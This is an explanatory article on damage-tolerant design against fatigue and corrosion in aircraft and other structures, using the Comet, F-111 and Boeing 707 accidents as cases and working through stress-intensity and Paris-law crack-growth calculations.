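# Damage-tolerant design and inspection intervals for fatigue and corrosion failures

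## How hidden defects grow, and three ways to design against them

Damage-tolerant design assumes that a structure already contains a crack or other defect. The engineer estimates how large the defect could be when the structure enters service, calculates how fast it will grow, and schedules inspections to find it before the structure breaks. The US Air Force wrote the method into its aircraft requirements in the early 1970s, and civil airliner rules followed in 1978. Much of the science came from aerospace, where light, strong alloys are unusually sensitive to flaws. But bridges, pressure vessels and reinforced concrete buildings also develop hidden damage that grows for years and can end in sudden collapse.

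### Why small loads crack strong parts

Stress is the force on a part divided by the area that carries it, so a weight hung from a steel rod causes twice the stress if the rod's cross-section is halved. Every metal has a yield strength, the stress at which it stretches permanently, and a higher stress at which it breaks. For about the first fifty years of powered flight, designers mainly kept stress below such limits, according to AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF*. (AFGROW is a crack-growth software project whose website hosts the US Air Force's handbook on damage tolerance.) The designers' reference was the limit load, which most flights never come near. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.301 Loads* (2010) defines it for airliners as the maximum load expected in service.

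A part can pass that test comfortably and still break from fatigue, which is cracking caused by repeated loads, each too small to break the part by itself. Each loading and unloading is one cycle. An airliner's cabin expands slightly as the aircraft climbs and contracts as it descends, so one flight usually counts as one cycle for the cabin. A wing goes through many more cycles in the same flight, from gusts, turns, taxiing and landing.

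This happens because a part carries stress unevenly. Stress concentrates around holes, sharp corners and scratches, and most of all at the tip of a crack. Wilson (1992), in *Linear Elastic Fracture Mechanics Primer*, a NASA introduction for working engineers, notes that the simple theory gives an infinite stress at a perfectly sharp tip. No real metal can bear that, so the metal yields in a tiny zone at the tip while the rest of the part stays well within its strength. When the load comes off, the surrounding metal springs back and squeezes the stretched zone, which yields again in the opposite direction. Each load cycle repeats this process and can lengthen the crack slightly, often by much less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The steps get bigger as the crack grows, because a longer crack loads its tip more severely.

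According to Wilson, cracks can start from impurities and voids in the metal, welding, heat treatment, and scratches or dents from mishandled tools. AFGROW's *Introduction to Damage Concepts and Behavior* reports that in tests of structures under simulated flight loads, cracks appeared fairly soon at most sharp corners and holes, and the structures spent about 95% of their lives with those cracks growing to failure. A polished laboratory bar has to form a crack first, but real structures are full of drilled holes, so the Air Force handbook allows no time for a crack to form. It concedes that this assumption may look unduly severe, but argues that it adds little weight or expense and that safety depends on it.

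### What corrosion adds

Corrosion is the deterioration of metal through a reaction with its surroundings. It does harm in two ways. The first is by removing metal. A thinner plate carries the same load at a higher stress, and a corrosion pit acts as a small notch where a fatigue crack can begin. The damage is often hidden. AFGROW's *The Effect of Environment and Corrosion* describes it growing under paint, around fasteners and between layers of aircraft skin, where the bulky corrosion product can build up enough pressure to pop the heads off rivets.

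The second way is stress corrosion cracking, in which steady tension and a corrosive environment together extend a crack, even without cyclic loading. The tension may come from the structure's own weight or from a tightened bolt.

Fatigue damage therefore accumulates with the number of cycles, and corrosion with time. An aircraft parked beside the sea for a year gains almost no fatigue damage but a full year of corrosion. The two also interact, since a corrosive environment can start fatigue cracks sooner and speed their growth.

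Engineers disagree somewhat about how far they can rule out stress corrosion. AFGROW's *Basic Information*, from the same handbook, says that stress corrosion has a design threshold, so good detail design and the right alloy can minimise or prevent it, whereas fatigue is hard to prevent but can be controlled. Wilson is more guarded about the threshold, because establishing a true one may take much longer than the laboratory test lasted, and a crack that seemed not to grow during the test may have been growing slowly.

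Corrosion is also harder to forecast. MASAAG, a British advisory group on the airworthiness of military aircraft structures, judges the prediction of fatigue crack growth to be generally more advanced than the prediction of corrosion. The Air Force handbook describes a maintenance practice consistent with this, called "find it – fix it": maintainers repair or replace corroded metal when they find it, without trying to calculate how long it could safely stay. This is expensive, and according to the handbook, the Air Force wants to move to forecasting. A schedule based on growth requires a growth rate, which is often unavailable for corrosion.

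### Why the damage is silent

An overloaded part made of ductile metal usually bends or stretches visibly before it fails, but a cracked part may give no warning. Wilson points out that a crack can cause brittle fracture with little notice, at working stresses well below the yield strength. The pilots' association AOPA, in *Metal Fatigue and Corrosion*, also tells aircraft owners that signs of metal fatigue are not typically visible to the naked eye.

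Residual strength is the load that a damaged structure can still carry. AFGROW's *Damage Growth Concepts* traces it over a structure's life. At first the crack is short and barely growing, and residual strength stays almost at its original value. It starts to fall as the structure ages, then drops quickly near the end because the crack is growing fast. The slow phase may take twenty to thirty years of service, but the final fracture is almost instantaneous.

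A structure keeps doing its job while a crack grows. A wing that has lost a quarter of its strength lifts the aircraft as well as a new one, as long as its remaining strength exceeds the load on it. Ordinary service shows only that the strength is still sufficient, not by how much, so years of trouble-free operation are weak evidence about whether there is a crack. Someone has to inspect the structure for cracks, or it has to be designed so that inspection is unnecessary.

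### One bracket, three methods

Engineers have three main ways of dealing with hidden defects, which they adopted roughly in sequence. The Comet airliner crashes of 1954 pushed civil designers towards the second, and the loss of an F-111 bomber in 1969 hastened the adoption of the third. A metal bracket that holds a wing flap in place and carries one heavy load on each flight can serve as an example.

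Under the safe-life method, the manufacturer puts a bracket in a test rig and loads it over and over. Suppose it lasts 60,000 cycles. The engineer divides that figure by a safety factor, and every bracket in the fleet goes in the bin when it reaches the resulting age, cracked or not. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from a factor of three in the FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), its guidance for airliner makers, and adjusts it for such things as the number of specimens and the severity of the test. A factor of three would retire this bracket at 20,000 flights. The factor is there because seemingly identical parts last for very different times, and because no test reproduces service exactly. Safe life has the great convenience that nobody needs to inspect anything. It also scraps a lot of sound brackets, and it protects poorly against the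 odd bad one. The Air Force's programme of 1958 used a factor of four and still, as Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish (2010), in *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety*, explain, rested on the assumption of initially flaw-free structure. A bracket with a deep tool mark is outside that assumption from its first flight. (Readers of NASA documents should beware: Wilson uses "safe-life" for parts that must survive four lifetimes with the largest flaw an inspection could have missed, which is much closer to damage tolerance.)

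A fail-safe design uses two brackets where one would do. If either breaks, the other can carry the required load until a mechanic notices the break and repairs it. The method allows the first bracket to fail completely and relies on the break being easy to see. The FAA's *Discussion of the Differences Between Fail-Safe and Damage Tolerant Philosophies* describes the older assumption that a general look over the area would reveal a broken element and that repair would follow very soon. Tiffany and colleagues credit fail-safe design with the greatest single gain in the structural safety of commercial airliners, partly because it also copes with damage that no growth calculation covers, such as a bird strike or a burst engine. However, two brackets of the same age have carried the same loads, and TU Delft's lecture *Design philosophies* warns that when all the members degrade together, the remaining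 ones may be unable to carry the load after the first breaks.

Damage tolerance is the ability of a structure to carry its required loads with a crack or other damage until inspection finds it. Applied to the bracket, it means assuming a small crack at the edge of a bolt hole from the first day, calculating how many flights the crack needs to become dangerous, and inspecting the bracket with a suitable instrument well before then. The bracket can stay on the aircraft until an inspection finds a crack. TU Delft calls this approach "safety by inspection", safe life "safety by retirement", and fail-safe "safety by design". The first label is fair because damage tolerance protects people only if the inspection takes place and finds the crack.

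The methods overlap in practice. A pair of brackets with a scheduled crack inspection is both fail-safe and damage-tolerant, and the FAA urges designers to give such duplicated structure high priority. For US airliners, the FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) states that a manufacturer may use safe life only after establishing that a damage-tolerance approach is impractical for the part in question, the standard example being landing gear.

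### The four quantities behind an inspection plan

An inspection plan for the bracket depends on four quantities.

The assumed starting size is the size of the crack that the engineer assumes is present at the outset, and it is deliberately pessimistic. For structure whose failure might go unnoticed until too late, the FAA asks engineers to assume the largest probable flaw from manufacturing or service damage. Engineers call this the "rogue flaw". Most brackets will never have one.

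A crack's growth rate is the length it gains per load cycle, or per month where corrosion drives the growth. The rate depends on the metal, the loads, the surroundings and the crack's current length. Engineers work it out from laboratory tests and a formula that relates growth to the loading at the crack tip.

The detectable crack size depends on the inspection as much as on the part. An electrical probe pressed against the metal finds much smaller cracks than a mechanic with a torch. Since any method sometimes misses cracks, engineers attach a probability to the size. In aviation, the detectable size is usually the one that an inspection finds 90% of the time, with 95% statistical confidence in that figure.

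The critical crack size is the size at which the structure can no longer carry the required load. For structure with no failed member, AFGROW's *Summary of Guidelines* sets the Air Force's minimum required load at limit load, the worst load the designers expected. A bracket whose crack has just reached critical size by that definition will probably survive today's flight, because the flight probably won't reach limit load. But the bracket can no longer survive that load, and nobody can predict which flight will reach it.

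All four can be shown on one graph, with the number of flights along the bottom and crack length up the side. A curve starts at the assumed starting size, stays nearly flat for many flights, then rises more and more steeply. It crosses a horizontal line at the detectable size and then a higher one at the critical size. The crack must be found and repaired between those two crossings. For inspection to work, that period must be long enough for at least one inspection, and preferably several, because any single one may miss the crack.

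As a hypothetical example, suppose the bracket starts with a 1 mm crack, which grows to a detectable 4 mm after 15,000 flights and a critical 25 mm after another 9,000. Inspecting every 3,000 flights gives three chances to find it. If inspections are 10,000 flights apart, the crack could be just too small to detect at one inspection and break the bracket before the next.

The shape of the curve also determines which improvements are worth making. If the metal in this example follows a typical growth pattern, an instrument that finds cracks of 2 mm instead of 4 mm adds about 6,000 flights to the time available, because the lower line then meets the curve where it is almost flat. A tougher bracket that tolerates a crack of 36 mm instead of 25 mm, with the same growth rate, adds only about 1,000, because a crack that large is growing quickly. The Air Force handbook makes a similar point about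 loads. Raising or lowering the highest stress in service by 10 to 20% would not normally change the life much, provided the crack grew at the same rate beforehand. Assuming a smaller starting size postpones the first inspection but does not change the time between the two lines.

For some parts, the two lines are so close together, or the curve between them is so steep, that no affordable inspection schedule would fit. The designer can then lower the stress so that cracks grow more slowly, or add a second member to carry the load. If neither is practical, or if inspectors can't reach the part, the remaining option is to return to safe life and retire the part by its age.

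## How safe-life and fail-safe designs failed: the Comet, the F-111 and the Boeing 707

A safe-life design depends on a fatigue test, which is useful only if the specimen resembles the parts in service. The de Havilland Comet's test specimen differed from the airliners in a way that made it last several times longer.

### The Comet's reassuring test

On 2 May 1952, the Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. It cruised at about twice the height of other airliners, so its cabin had to hold a pressure difference of 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than usual. British rules required that the cabin not break below twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed it for two and a half times working pressure and tested sections of it to twice working pressure. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the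 Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the company expected the cabin to last about 10,000 flights, or ten years. De Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set Britain's airworthiness standards, believed that a cabin that survived double pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue at normal pressure.

By 1953 that belief was weakening, and draft rules called for repeated-pressure tests. De Havilland's engineers took a 26-foot front section of cabin from earlier strength tests and pressurised it about 16,000 more times, until it failed from a fatigue crack at a window corner. No Comet in service had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the margin looked enormous.

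On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP broke up near the island of Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services, and a committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Board considered vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, fatigue in the wing, defective window panels and an engine fire, which seemed the most likely cause. Engineers modified the fleet to guard against every suspected cause. Nobody suspected fatigue in the cabin structure, partly because pressure loads are much less frequent than gust loads on a wing, and partly because the test section had survived a total of about 18,000 pressure cycles. Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March. On 8 April a second one, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples after 900 flights, killing 21.

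The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a government research centre, then put a third Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank of water and simulated flights by pumping water in and out of the cabin. Water barely compresses, so a burst does little damage, whereas a cabin full of air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb. G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service, and its cabin burst after about 1,830 simulated flights, for a total of roughly 3,060.

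The test cabin burst during a "proving test", which the RAE ran about every 1,000 cycles to 11 pounds per square inch, a third above normal pressure. Photograph captions in the inquiry report give 10.4 pounds, presumably the pressure reached on the way up. The court thought the overload made little difference, because a few more normal cycles would have spread the crack in much the same way.

De Havilland's section had lasted more than five times as long because the company had taken it to double pressure twice before the fatigue test, a treatment no Comet in service had received. Measurements on G-ALYU indicated that the stress at the window corners was probably over 40,000 pounds per square inch in normal flight, in an alloy that broke at about 65,000. By simple arithmetic, double pressure would put the stress well above the breaking point, but the metal survived because it stretched permanently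 at the corners. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin squeezed the stretched metal, as happens at a crack tip, so later pressurisations produced a lower peak tension there. This effect, which engineers call cold working, improved the fatigue life of the corners before the test began.

The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a retrospective on the accidents, attributes the misleading result largely to cold working. The court called cold working at least a partial explanation. It also noted that the test section was incomplete and that a stiff bulkhead closed its open end near the windows, which would have altered the stresses around them. De Havilland's chief structural engineer told the court he had known that the earlier overloads might lengthen the section's life, but that the result had seemed to leave the fleet such an ample margin that the company could accept it. In 1956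 Britain began requiring a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been through strength tests.

Even without the cold working, 16,000 cycles would have been weak evidence for a life of 10,000 flights, since the ratio is only 1.6. The court's technical advisers expected the lives of nominally identical structures to vary by at least nine to one at such high stresses, so a single test couldn't show whether its specimen was one of the strong ones.

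### Where the cracks began

On the Comet G-ALYP, the crack probably started at a bolt hole near the corner of a small roof window that covered a radio direction-finding aerial. On G-ALYU, it started at the corner of an escape hatch. Nobody knows where it started on G-ALYY, because the wreckage sank in about 3,300 feet of water and searchers recovered very little of it. The RAE declined to give a definite cause for that accident, though it noted that cabin fatigue would fit. Popular accounts blame the Comet's square passenger windows, and the FAA's retrospective also emphasizes "squarish" windows. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* (2017), by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, lists blaming the passenger windows among the common mistakes about the aircraft.

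On the evidence, the shape of the passenger windows did not start either of the failures that investigators could trace. The popular story still has some basis, because De Havilland's own test section failed at a cabin window and the court concluded that stresses were too high around openings in general, including the windows.

Withey (1997), in *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I*, used modern crack-growth methods to estimate that the Elba crack grew from a defect of about 0.1 mm. Withey (2019), in *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, examined a replica of the fracture surface under an electron microscope and identified a starting defect about 1.5 mm long at the edge of the bolt hole. A plate hid the growing crack from outside view. Using growth rates from later tank tests on another Comet, G-ALYR, Withey calculated a life of 1,272 flights, compared with the 1,290 that the Elba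 aircraft made.

That agreement is probably closer than the calculation justifies. Withey's calculation uses a theoretical skin stress of 128 megapascals, but the RAE had measured about 69 in the general skin. Because crack growth in this equation varies with the fifth power of stress, the lower figure would lengthen the life about 22 times. Neither figure is quite right, since the true stress near the window was higher than in the general skin. The starting crack size matters even more. Putting the 1997 estimate of 0.1 mm into the 2019 equation gives about 74,000 flights. A manufacturing defect of about a millimetre, invisible in service, could cause an aircraft that would otherwise have lasted indefinitely to break up in its second year.

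### Dividing the test life by four

The US Air Force had a fatigue crisis in 1958, when four B-47 bombers broke up in four weeks. Boeing had designed the B-47 for static strength alone, and according to AFGROW, crews had recently begun flying this high-altitude bomber on low-level missions that were harder on the airframe. The Air Force responded with the programme that introduced its safe-life factor of four. Under this factor, a fighter meant to fly 4,000 hours had to survive a 16,000-hour test (Lincoln, 2000, *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements*).

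The factor has a statistical basis. Engineers often describe the spread of fatigue lives with a Weibull distribution, whose shape number, k, is high when lives cluster and low when they scatter. Lincoln gives shape numbers of 4 to 6 for aluminium structures and 2 to 3 for high-strength steel. If the test specimen was typical and lasted T hours, the share of parts that fail before a much earlier age t is roughly (t/T)^k. Retiring parts at a quarter of the tested life makes that share (1/4)^k, or about one in 4,000 when k is 6 and one in 64 when k is 3. Lincoln estimates that the desired reliability requires a factor of about 3.5 when k is 6 and perhaps as high as 13 when k is 3.

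The Comet illustrates how much the choice of factor matters. Dividing G-ALYU's 3,060 cycles by three would have retired the fleet at 1,020 flights, early enough to prevent the Elba accident but too late to prevent the one near Naples, if fatigue caused that one too. Dividing by four would have retired both aircraft before they crashed.

But no factor protects a part like the bracket with the deep tool mark, because it may fail at an age almost unrelated to T.

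### The F-111 and the cold proof test

The F-111 was a bomber whose wings swung back on high-strength steel pivots for high-speed flight. In fatigue tests, the box that carried the wings failed after a few hundred hours, again in February 1969 and again that June, and the contractor modified the design each time. A new box then survived 16,000 simulated hours. Because the test loads were harsher than those the Air Force expected in service, it took this as proof of a 6,000-hour life with a safety factor of four.

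On 22 December 1969 an F-111 lost its left wing while pulling up from a rocket-firing pass in Nevada. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016), in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*, report that the aircraft had flown 107 hours and was pulling about 3.5 g, less than half its design limit. The steel of the wing pivot fitting contained a 23.4 by 5.9 mm flaw, which fatigue had extended only slightly before the steel snapped.

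The flaw dated from manufacture. Lincoln describes it as a crack that formed as the part cooled after forging, while AFGROW's handbook calls it a forging lap, a fold in the metal. Either way, it had passed three kinds of inspection at the factory:

- Magnetic particle inspection uses iron powder, which gathers at cracks in magnetised steel. The part was so large and oddly shaped that the magnetic field was too weak at the flaw to move the powder.
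- Ultrasonic inspection looks for echoes from inside the metal, but the flaw lay at an angle that this set-up could not detect.
- X-rays probably failed because the flaw was so tightly closed and because of its orientation.

Longer fatigue testing would not have exposed the problem, because the flaw was in one particular fitting and not in the design.

The Air Force needed to know which of its other F-111s had similar flaws. Inspectors could not reliably find them, so an advisory panel proposed loading every aircraft hard enough to break any that had a dangerous flaw. Mechanics chilled each F-111 to −40°C and loaded it to its design limits of +7.33 g and −2.4 g.

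The cold makes the test informative because it lowers the steel's fracture toughness, which is its resistance to the sudden spread of a crack, so a smaller crack is enough to break it. If an aircraft survives the full load at −40°C, the parts the test fully loaded contain no crack as large as the critical size at that temperature. The critical size is larger in warmer air, so any remaining crack must grow at least from the cold critical size to the warm one before the wing can fail at the same load. Engineers can calculate how long that growth takes. Suppose, for illustration, that the two sizes are 2 mm and 4 mm and the growth between them takes 3,000 hours. Repeating the proof test after 1,500 flying hours would then leave half the growth time as a margin. The Air Force's actual interval was about 1,500 flying hours.

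A proof test gives an upper limit on crack size without anyone seeing a crack, but the limit applies only on the day of the test. After a door repair in November 1953, engineers pressurised the Elba Comet's cabin to 11 pounds per square inch, and it passed. The aircraft broke up two months and about 470 flying hours later. The test had ruled out any crack big enough to burst the cabin at that pressure, but nobody had calculated how soon a smaller one could become critical at normal pressure, and no repeat test was due in time.

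By February 1972 the Air Force had tested 340 F-111s. Over the life of the programme, 11 aircraft suffered major failures on the test rig. Lincoln states that each would otherwise have failed in flight before reaching its fatigue-tested life. These failures are stronger evidence against safe life than the 1969 crash. Metallurgists could not reproduce the crashed aircraft's original flaw in the laboratory, and no other F-111 was found with a similar one. Lincoln thinks that if the crash had been the method's only failure, the Air Force would probably have dismissed it as a freak event and kept using safe life.

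### A fail-safe tail that nobody inspected properly

Civil designers had turned to fail-safe structure in response to the Comet failures. Wanhill and colleagues describe a later analysis of the Comet's shell, whose frames had openings for the lengthwise stiffeners to pass through. It found that the shell could have tolerated long, easily visible cracks midway between these openings, but not along the line of the openings, where it had no straps to stop them. Airliners began to include such backup structure in the late 1950s.

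In January 1973, an F-4 fighter crashed in Nevada after a wing failure, and the Air Force learned how much such backup depends on inspection. Lincoln took the accident as proof that a structure is fail-safe only if an inspection programme will find a broken member before a second one fails.

Four years later, the crash of a Boeing 707 freighter showed the airlines the same thing. On 14 May 1977, the aircraft, operated by the British company Dan-Air, was approaching Lusaka in Zambia in good weather when the right half of its horizontal tail came off. The tail normally pushes down to keep the nose up. Without half of it, the aircraft pitched nose-down and dived into the ground from about 800 feet, killing all six people aboard. It had flown 47,621 hours and made 16,723 landings, according to *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78*, the official British investigation (Wilkinson, 1979).

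The rear spar, the beam that carried most of the tail's load, had three lengthwise members called chords, at the top, middle and bottom. If an attachment at the top chord failed, Boeing intended the other two chords to carry the load. According to the FAA's *Boeing 707-300*, an earlier 707 had a smaller tail with two chords, and Boeing had shown by test that it could survive the failure of the upper one. For the larger tail, Boeing added the third chord and used analysis, judging the old tests to be representative. Flight tests then showed that the new tail twisted too easily, so Boeing replaced part of the aluminium upper skin with stainless steel. The stiffer steel put more load than expected into the fasteners along the top chord. A fatigue crack began at the eleventh fastener hole, well outboard of the attachment where the designers had expected any failure. Neither British nor American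 rules then required a fatigue test for structure that the manufacturer had declared fail-safe.

The crack grew slowly enough to leave plenty of time to find it with a suitable instrument. Wilkinson found that once it was about 7 mm long, its growth settled to roughly 1 mm every 125 flights, before it advanced in sudden jumps near the end. Investigators estimated that the top chord broke completely about 7,200 flights after the crack started, which was more than two-fifths of all the flights the aircraft made.

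Wanhill and colleagues infer that Boeing's recommended inspection of the tail was visual, because it took less than half an hour. The Accidents Investigation Branch (2022), in findings that the FAA has republished online, concluded that neither this inspection nor Dan-Air's less specific one could have detected a partial crack, though either would probably have found a completely broken chord. The inspections were therefore useful only after the chord broke, a period much shorter than the 7,200 flights of slow crack growth before it.

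Bruising on the broken surfaces indicated that the tail had held together for some time after that, but it evidently failed before the next adequate inspection. After the accident, engineers cut the top chord of another 707 tail and loaded the tail. The spar broke at about the load they estimated for the Dan-Air approach, and a pilot raising the nose normally could produce loads 20% higher. So the backup was too weak as well as too rarely checked. Better inspection could have made up for that weakness by finding the crack while the top chord still carried load.

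Inspectors found cracks in the same spar on 38 of the 521 aircraft of this type in service, or 7%. The FAA ordered inspections every 375 flights, and in 1979 it required operators to add a fourth chord.

### The rules that followed

By then the Air Force had rewritten its requirements. Its general standard of September 1972 adopted damage tolerance after the F-111 investigation, and a detailed specification, MIL-A-83444, followed in July 1974. The specification set the initial crack sizes that designers had to assume. For structure that relied on slow crack growth, these included a 1.27 mm corner crack at a fastener hole and a surface crack 3.18 mm deep elsewhere. Such a crack had to take at least two inspection periods to grow to failure if inspectors could reach the part, or at least two design lifetimes if they could not.

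These figures assumed that competent factory inspectors might miss flaws up to the specified sizes but would catch anything larger. The flaw that brought down the F-111 was considerably larger than the specification's surface crack, so a fitting designed to the new rule could still have failed early if inspectors had missed a flaw that size.

On 1 December 1978, the FAA issued Amendment 25-45, which required manufacturers of new airliner designs to evaluate damage tolerance and base inspections on the results. Until then, a manufacturer could show either that a structure was fail-safe or that it would stay free of fatigue cracks throughout its service life. Regulators and industry were already discussing such a change before the Lusaka accident, but the FAA reports that many people consider the accident the final catalyst. According to Wanhill and colleagues, civil authorities are stricter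 than the Air Force about structures that nobody can inspect, which they treat as safe-life however slowly the cracks grow.

Applying the new method to the Air Force's existing aircraft took more than a million working hours during the 1970s and 1980s. Lincoln rates the resulting safety as high but considers inspection the weaker part of the method. An inspector is considerably more likely to miss a significant crack than a manufacturer is to deliver a part with a flaw larger than assumed. Lincoln therefore advises engineers to check whether the calculated inspection intervals are still short enough for aircraft old enough to be cracking in many places.

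## How fast a crack grows and when it becomes critical

The Air Force's 1974 specification required a crack of a stated starting size to take at least two inspection periods to grow to failure. To check a design against such a rule, an engineer has to calculate the size at which a crack breaks the part and the number of load cycles the crack takes to grow to that size. Both calculations use a quantity called stress intensity.

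### Stress intensity and the critical size

The theoretical stress at a sharp crack tip is infinite, so comparing it with the metal's strength would imply that a part with any such crack breaks under any load. In the 1920s, A. A. Griffith of the Royal Aircraft Establishment avoided this problem by considering energy instead. A crack spreads when its growth releases enough elastic energy to create the new surfaces. The Nevil Shute Norway Foundation, which commemorates the novelist and aircraft engineer, credits Griffith with the foundations of fracture mechanics. In the 1950s, George Irwin of the US Naval Research Laboratory adapted the idea to metals and made it easier for engineers to use.

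Irwin's stress intensity, K, is a number that combines stress and crack size to describe how severely the crack tip is loaded:

K = Yσ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress in the part well away from the crack. For a crack with a tip at each end, a is half its length. Y corrects for the shape of the part and the crack, and equals 1 for a crack in the middle of a very wide plate. With stress in megapascals (MPa) and length in metres, K is in MPa√m.

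At a small distance r ahead of the crack tip, the stress is about K/√(2πr), so K determines the stresses near the tip. A long crack in a lightly loaded panel and a short crack in a heavily loaded one can have the same K, and the stresses near their tips are then the same. Engineers can therefore test a small specimen in a laboratory and apply the result to a wing.

The part breaks when K reaches the metal's fracture toughness, which a laboratory measures by pulling cracked specimens until they snap. Setting K equal to the toughness, Kc, and rearranging gives the critical crack size:

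critical a = (1/π) × (Kc/Yσ)²

For example, a wide aluminium panel with a crack through its centre might have a Y of 1, a toughness of 40 MPa√m and a stress of 160 MPa at limit load. The critical half-length is then (40 / (1 × 160))² / π = 0.0199 m, or about 20 mm, so the crack becomes critical when it measures about 40 mm from tip to tip.

Because the stress is squared, halving it makes the critical size four times larger. If the stress on an ordinary flight is 80 MPa, the panel would survive such flights until the crack's half-length reached about 80 mm, but it would have lost its required strength at 20 mm.

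Y is usually the difficult part to determine in a real structure. Handbooks list solutions for K only for simple shapes and loads, according to *SIFBench* (2025), a benchmark for machine-learning models that estimate K. For more complicated cases, engineers run a computer simulation with a very fine mesh around the crack tip, which takes some expertise to set up.

### The Paris law

Stress intensity also governs how fast a crack grows below the critical size. Paul Paris and Fazil Erdogan published the usual form of the relation in 1963:

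da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

The left-hand side is the growth per cycle. ΔK is the difference between the highest and lowest stress intensity in the cycle, which engineers calculate by putting the stress range, Δσ, into the formula for K. C and m come from tests. On a graph with logarithmic scales, growth rate against ΔK is close to a straight line over a wide middle range, and m is the slope of that line. If m is 3, doubling ΔK makes the crack grow eight times as fast.

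Suppose each cycle on the illustrative panel has a stress range of 80 MPa, m is 3 and C is 10⁻¹⁰ (for growth in metres per cycle). Let the starting half-length be 1.27 mm, which the Air Force used for a corner crack at a fastener hole. ΔK is then 80 × √(π × 0.00127), or about 5.05 MPa√m. Its cube is about 129, so the crack grows by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ metres in the first cycle. At that rate, it would take about 77,000 cycles to grow by a millimetre.

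The rate does not stay the same, so the engineer has to add up the cycles over every small step of growth. For m = 3 and Y = 1, integration gives the number of cycles between a starting size a₀ and a final size a₁:

N = 2/(C(Δσ√π)³) × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁)

The first factor is about 7,015. With both sizes in metres, the bracket is 28.06 − 7.09, or 20.97. Their product is about 147,000 cycles.

| Half-length (mm) | ΔK (MPa√m) | Growth per 1,000 cycles (mm) | Cycles since the start |
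|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27 | 5.1 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 2.54 | 7.1 | 0.036 | 58,000 |
| 5.08 | 10.1 | 0.10 | 98,000 |
| 6.35 | 11.3 | 0.14 | 109,000 |
| 10.16 | 14.3 | 0.29 | 127,000 |
| 19.9 | 20.0 | 0.80 | 147,000 |

Crack growth accelerates because ΔK rises as the crack lengthens, and a higher ΔK makes the crack grow faster. The first doubling in length takes about 58,000 cycles, the second 41,000 and the third 29,000. The crack grows 5 mm in the first 109,000 cycles and more than 13 mm in the last 38,000.

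The number of cycles a crack takes to reach its critical length is much more sensitive to everyday loads than to the rare worst load. Raising the stress at limit load by 10% shrinks the critical half-length from 19.9 to 16.4 mm, but shortens this life by only about 5,000 cycles. Raising the everyday stress range by 10% shortens it by about 37,000 cycles, a quarter of the total. With the fifth-power relation that Withey used for the Comet, the reduction would be 38%.

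### Cracks in a real cabin

After the Comet accidents, British researchers watched cracks grow in a complete cabin. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes their tests on the Comet G-ALYR, which had made 747 pressurised flights. The researchers put its fuselage in a water tank and brought the total to 11,319 pressure cycles. They stripped the paint from the corners of the openings, followed the cracks through an inverted periscope, and repaired each opening when a crack seemed about to spread rapidly.

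Cracks appeared at sixteen corners of nine windows and two escape hatches. All started at rivet holes, even though the stress at the edge of an opening was about twice that at the outer row of rivets. The researchers thought the sharp edge of a countersunk hole might triple the stress locally.

The researchers saw the first crack at 5,248 cycles, when it was 0.20 inches (5 mm) long. After another 794 cycles it had reached 6.25 inches (159 mm), and they judged that the cabin was about to burst. That window corner had used up 87% of its life before anyone saw a crack. From all their growth curves, they estimated that a crack 0.25 inches (6.35 mm) long had about 10% of its life left.

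The illustrative panel has 26% of its life left at the same length, 6.35 mm, but its crack starts at 1.27 mm. If the crack started at 0.1 mm, Withey's 1997 estimate for the Elba aircraft, only 6% would remain. So the simple law gives roughly the right shape of curve.

The formula does worse on the details, because its constant Y cannot reproduce how individual cracks behaved. Most of the G-ALYR cracks seemed critical at about 6.5 inches, but one at an escape hatch burst the cabin at 2.75 inches. Another reached 7.1 inches and then ran to about 12 feet in a single cycle. The frames behind the skin also affected crack growth. One crack jumped two inches in a single cycle between a window and the nearest frame, which then slowed it. Another ran into a rivet hole, which blunts a crack tip, and stopped there for more than 1,800 cycles.

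The first crack also sped up more at the end than the Paris law would suggest. It was growing by 0.009 inches per cycle when it reached the frame at 4.4 inches, and by 0.10 inches per cycle at 6.25 inches. With an exponent of 3, that increase in length would raise the growth rate by about 70%, but it rose elevenfold. The frame had probably been holding the crack back. As K approaches the toughness, the crack also starts to grow by tearing, which the Paris law doesn't account for. Four cracks ran catastrophically before the researchers could stop the test, partly because the researchers had misjudged the growth rates.

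Cracks probably grew even faster in service. In the earlier tank test of G-ALYU, the rig had loaded the wings as well as the cabin, and a crack at one of the aircraft's windows grew two to six times as fast as those in G-ALYR. At such rates, the 794 cycles would fall to between about 130 and 400. With an exponent of 3, a stress range only about 60% higher makes a crack grow four times as fast. Atkinson and colleagues called their data too meagre for reliable analysis, but concluded that the usual simplifications in a full-scale fatigue test are likely to make a structure last longer than it would in service.

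### Where the simple law fails

Below a certain ΔK, called the growth threshold, a long crack does not measurably grow. The Paris law has no threshold, so for a small enough crack it gives some growth where a test would show none, which is an error on the safe side.

Very small cracks cause an error in the other direction, because they can grow faster than a law fitted to long cracks predicts, and sometimes grow below the long-crack threshold. Their growth is also erratic, because each grain boundary can affect a crack only a few metal grains long. Andrew Halfpenny of the fatigue-analysis company nCode told Aerospace Testing International that many tiny cracks may never have the energy to cross a boundary, but that an extra pull at the right time is enough to get one across.

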